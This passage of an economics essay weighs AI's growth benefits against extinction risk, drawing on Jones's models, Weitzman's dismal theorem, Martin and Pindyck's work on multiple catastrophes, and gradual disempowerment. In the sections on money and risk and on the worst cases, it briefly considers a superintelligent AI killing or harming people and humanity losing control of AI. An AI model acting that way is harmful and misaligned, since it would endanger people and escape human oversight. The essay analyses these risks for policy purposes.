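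This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of all future generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put the gains from AI and the danger into one model. AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

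$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} \le \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $c$ is consumption per person, $u(c)$ the welfare from a year of life, $u'(c)$ the welfare from one more dollar, $g$ the growth rate and $\delta$ the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for an average American, whose year of life is worth about $250,000 and who consumes about $40,000. The right side is 10, so society starts using AI. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, and society stops when the left side reaches 10.

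In Jones's model, how long society keeps using AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, measured by a parameter $\gamma$. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare ($\gamma = 1$), society continues for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold over that time, with a one in three chance that everyone dies. If $\gamma$ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

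If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5 and society should never start using AI, whichever value of $\gamma$ is correct. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but with $\gamma = 1$, switching from one to the other changes the advice from 40 years of AI to none.

Income also affects the answer. With $\gamma = 2$, the left side is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, so she would accept even the 2 percent risk. It is 13 for someone who consumes twice the average, so he would refuse the 1 percent risk. The risk a population will tolerate therefore depends partly on how its pay is distributed.

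Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. Using AI may kill everyone at once, but if humanity survives, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes unlimited, and people perhaps live twice as long. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, longer lives |
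|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, raising growth from 10 percent to unlimited consumption hardly changes the answer, but longer lives change it a great deal. Jones assumes the death rate halves from 1 to 0.5 percent a year and discounts future years by a further 1 percent. The discounted years of life then rise from 1/0.02 = 50 to 1/0.015 = 67, which would justify a 25 percent chance of losing them all even if consumption didn't change. A government weighing this gamble would therefore learn more from a forecast of medical progress than from a better forecast of GDP.

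Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. With unlimited consumption, $\gamma = 2$ and a much lower discount rate, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length but rises to 91 percent if they double, because the model also counts the longer lives of future generations. I doubt many people who care about the future would accept a 91 percent risk. The model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, and Jones acknowledges that many people consider the second worse.

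Jones favours a $\gamma$ above 1 because at 1 or below, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the New York Fed economist Danial Lashkari points out that studies of how the value of life rises with income imply a $\gamma$ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. These estimates count against relying on the lower rows of the table, but the studies cover ordinary differences in income, so they are weak evidence about a 55-fold increase.

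For smaller gains, $\gamma$ matters much less, and income forecasts become useful. Suppose the GDP gains in Anthropic's three scenarios were permanent, raised everyone's consumption by the same percentage and came with no medical benefits. With $\gamma = 2$, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 0.3 percent in the modest scenario, 1.3 percent in the substantial one and 3.9 percent in the extreme one. With $\gamma = 1$, it would be 4.5 percent in the extreme scenario. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous system therefore needs some forecast of how much it would add to incomes and who would receive the money. A knowledge worker whose pay falls has no reason to accept any risk unless she gains in some other way.

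These calculations assume that the only options are to proceed with AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause and finds cases in which pausing is best.

### How much is prevention worth?

Two years later, Jones (2025) took the arrival of AI as given in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, nearly $5 trillion a year in the United States, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

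Optimal spending on reducing the risk falls to 5.9 percent of GDP if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5 percent if society also values one future generation as large as today's population. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third.

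Spending nothing is best, approximately, when

$$\xi\,T \times \phi\,\delta_0\,V < 1$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ the number of years, $\phi$ the removable share, $\delta_0$ the risk without any spending, and $V$ the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 120. Jones's main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the first dollar would already be wasted.

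The table shows the solutions to Jones's exact equation for different estimates of the risk, with his other assumptions unchanged. The tournament forecasts run to 2100, and the table spreads the forecast risk evenly over those years.

| Source of the estimate | Risk over ten years | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.05% | Nothing |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 0.4% | About 5% of GDP |
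| Jones's main case | 1% | 15.8% of GDP |
| Hubinger's minimum | 10% | About 40% of GDP |

A treasury that can't choose between these estimates can't use the formula to set a budget. But it can still conclude that current spending is hard to defend unless the superforecasters are roughly right or the money would achieve very little.

Jones compares his figures with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. He concedes that there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

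### Can money reduce the risk?

The effectiveness of spending is the least reliable number in that calculation because nobody has measured it. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, writing that the only known method is to slow progress dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the method, the cost of prevention is mostly lost growth rather than researchers' salaries, so estimating it requires growth forecasts.

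Gans also questions the risk itself. He addresses the argument that a superintelligent AI would kill people because they threaten its existence. He replies that people don't threaten things they find economically valuable, so the AI would have no motive to kill them. This weakens the case for one route to extinction, but it doesn't cover an AI that harms people while pursuing some other goal. Companies also already retire valuable models when they have better ones, so being valuable may not protect an AI. Gans would rather see more attention given to people who use AI to do harm, a danger he expects to arrive first.

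Past spending on asteroid defence, which addresses another extinction risk, suggests that governments don't value lives as Jones does. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion learning to find and deflect asteroids, which lowered the chance of a fatal impact over ten years by 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones uses $7.5 million per life for the same ten-year horizon.

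Governments may spend little on AI safety because voters don't regard extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths, or because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier's other explanation is that countries free-ride. If the United States makes AI safer, people everywhere benefit whether or not their governments paid. If it slows its own companies, poorer countries that want the growth may take more risks. A low budget reflects what governments have been willing to do and isn't evidence that the danger is small.

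### When the worst cases dominate

Even a small chance of disaster can dominate a cost-benefit analysis if nobody knows how bad the disaster could be. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a version of this, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Extreme outcomes are harder to rule out when data are limited. Consider a quantity that follows a bell curve. If a forecaster knows exactly how much it varies, an outcome five standard deviations below average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate the variation from ten observations, the same outcome becomes roughly a thousand times as likely, because her estimate may be too low. Distributions like this have fat tails, which means the chance of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse.

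An extra dollar becomes more valuable to people as they get poorer. In the invented example below, its value is inversely proportional to consumption.

| Consumption left after the disaster | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1% | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.7% | 0.008% | 150 | 0.01 |
| 0.005% | 0.001% | 22,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.0000002% | 0.0001% | 490 million | 490 |

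The values in the last column eventually grow without limit, which seems to imply that people today should sacrifice almost everything to provide one more dollar in the worst case. But nobody could live on two billionths of today's consumption, so Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and ties it to the value of a statistical life or, more loosely, of civilisation.

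The floor removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on a value nobody knows. Under Weitzman's formula, if avoiding the end of civilisation is worth 1,000 years of consumption per person, people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of civilisation ending. If it is worth 100 years, the figure is 33 percent.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only "under limited conditions" on uncertainty and attitudes to risk. Jones's models don't meet those conditions, because they treat death as a fixed loss to each person, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs a person $10. People who cite Weitzman to argue that any imaginable catastrophe should override jobs policy are claiming too much. But his more modest point still holds, that a forecaster who leaves out the worst outcomes has made an assumption that may decide the result. Weitzman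 (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to their particular form.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of nightmare scenarios, though his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more worrying. He recommended judging each danger by how much people know about it. Astronomers estimate that the risk from asteroids is small because they have records of past collisions, but there is no such record for AI more capable than people.

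### Several dangers, one budget

A government that faces several catastrophes can't just rank them and avert them in order. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters that will each halve future consumption. With $\gamma = 2$, people would give up 40 percent of their present and future consumption to avert one disaster while the other remained a threat. Averting either one costs 35 percent, so each project looks worthwhile.

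Yet the best choice is to avert only one. People would give up at most 60 percent to avert both, so after giving up 40 percent for the first, they would give up only a third of what remained for the second, less than the 35 percent it costs. Paying for the first makes them poorer, so each further dollar is harder to spare.

Starting with the most serious danger can also be a mistake. In another example, three catastrophes would cost 33, 20 and 20 percent of consumption to avert. If society can avert only one, the first is the best choice. Averting all three would be better than averting only the first, but the best plan is to avert only the second and third.

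Martin and Pindyck model disasters that destroy consumption rather than lives. The difficulty disappears when there are only a few projects and they are small relative to the economy. A country can easily afford both an office for AI safety and a wage-insurance trial. But the difficulty returns at the scale Jones proposes. With $\gamma = 2$, someone who has given up 15.8 percent of her consumption for safety loses 41 percent more welfare from the next dollar of tax than she would have otherwise. That matters if the same taxpayers must also finance transfers to displaced workers, which would come to about 9 percent of GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

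### Acting on probabilities that nobody can check

A different objection is that policy shouldn't be based on a probability nobody can test, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Human extinction caused by AI has neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory, and a forecaster's success on everyday questions doesn't show that she can estimate this risk.

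Surveys of experts don't solve the problem, because the answers shift with the wording of the question. Lashkari quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many questions in the largest survey of AI researchers were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction.

The objection is strong against precise budgets, since the figures in the table above range from zero to 40 percent of GDP, but it is a weaker reason to do nothing. Weitzman rejected treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero, which is what a government does when it ignores the risk. Many of the disputed probability estimates also aren't tiny.

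Some measures are worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

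Hospitals with spare capacity help in a pandemic whether or not AI contributed to it, and an agency that can pay benefits quickly helps after a cyberattack as well as after a wave of layoffs. This makes resilience easier to justify than a programme that helps only if one disputed estimate is correct. But resilience helps people recover, which they can't do after extinction and might not be able to do after losing control of AI, so someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate would still want prevention.

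### The case for studying jobs

Labour-market analysis can be worth doing even if catastrophe is the larger problem, because the value of research also depends on what the next study can change. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that people will still need an income. This is a weaker reason to study jobs, because an unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one.

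Suppose a study of wage insurance leads to a better scheme that makes a million displaced workers $10 better off each for one year, a total benefit of $10 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, a study of AI safety that lowers Americans' risk of extinction by three in a billion is worth about the same to them. A good safety study might lower the risk by far more than that, or not at all, and nobody could tell afterwards, whereas a labour economist can at least check whether claimants were better off.

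Labour economists can also use payroll records, surveys and experience with earlier programmes to identify who needs help. In the conference volume that Agrawal and colleagues edited, Manning and Aguirre find that many American workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI are well placed to adapt. The exceptions are 7.2 million people, mostly in clerical and administrative work. A labour ministry can use this finding to target support whatever the chance of human extinction.

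The argument from expertise has limits. Four of the volume's sixteen papers are about labour, distribution and human welfare, while one, Jones's, is about existential risk. An economist may find easier questions on a problem that few other economists work on. Economists also have relevant skills, since they routinely study free-riding, liability and the cost of delay. Jones's talk slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), cover both the share of GDP paid to labour and catastrophic risk.

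So the premises support moving some people and money towards preventing catastrophe, particularly into areas where almost nobody works now, but they don't show that a specialist in unemployment insurance should retrain as an AI safety researcher.

### When losing work means losing influence

Catastrophic risk and labour-market analysis may not be separate subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

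The changes can also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from data centres depends less on voters and more on the companies that own the data centres. Those companies can then win rules that favour further automation. This could happen even if every step were legal and profitable and every AI did what its owner asked.

On this view, a falling labour share matters for pay and is also an early sign of catastrophe. Grey and Segerie similarly class mass unemployment and concentrated power as systemic risks, which arise from AI's place in society rather than from the harmful behaviour of a single system. Lashkari asks whether such outcomes should count as existential even if nobody dies.

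One objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has received large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. Supporters of the argument can answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Neither example shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's labour.

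Some AI safety researchers argue instead that if every AI reliably served its user, people could ask their AIs to warn them when they were losing influence and to help them organise against it. That would help people who hadn't noticed the loss, but it would do less about competition, since a firm may know exactly where automation is leading and still be unable to stop without losing its customers. Gans is more relaxed about the outcome. He replied "have you seen those humans?" when asked whether he would really be happy to be ruled by a superintelligence instead of by people.

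The mechanism is plausible, but the argument's claim of permanence needs more support than its claim that workers would lose bargaining power, because people have won political rights before from governments that didn't want to grant them. A forecaster could make the idea easier to test by publishing, next to the labour share, how much tax revenue comes from wages and how much from capital. If revenue from capital replaces revenue from wages and governments remain just as responsive to voters, the argument is weaker.

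### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics of warnings about extinction often argue that they distract the public from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

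That is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But people reading headlines can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a research institute a limited number of posts. Chevalier reports that Congress and the president kept up spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk. It isn't clear, though, that spending on asteroid defence came at the expense of spending on AI risk.

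Labour-market analysis competes least with work on catastrophic risk when the same project serves both. For example, a regular survey of workers' tasks would help a labour ministry see which scenario is under way and show a safety regulator how much of the economy already runs without a person checking the results.
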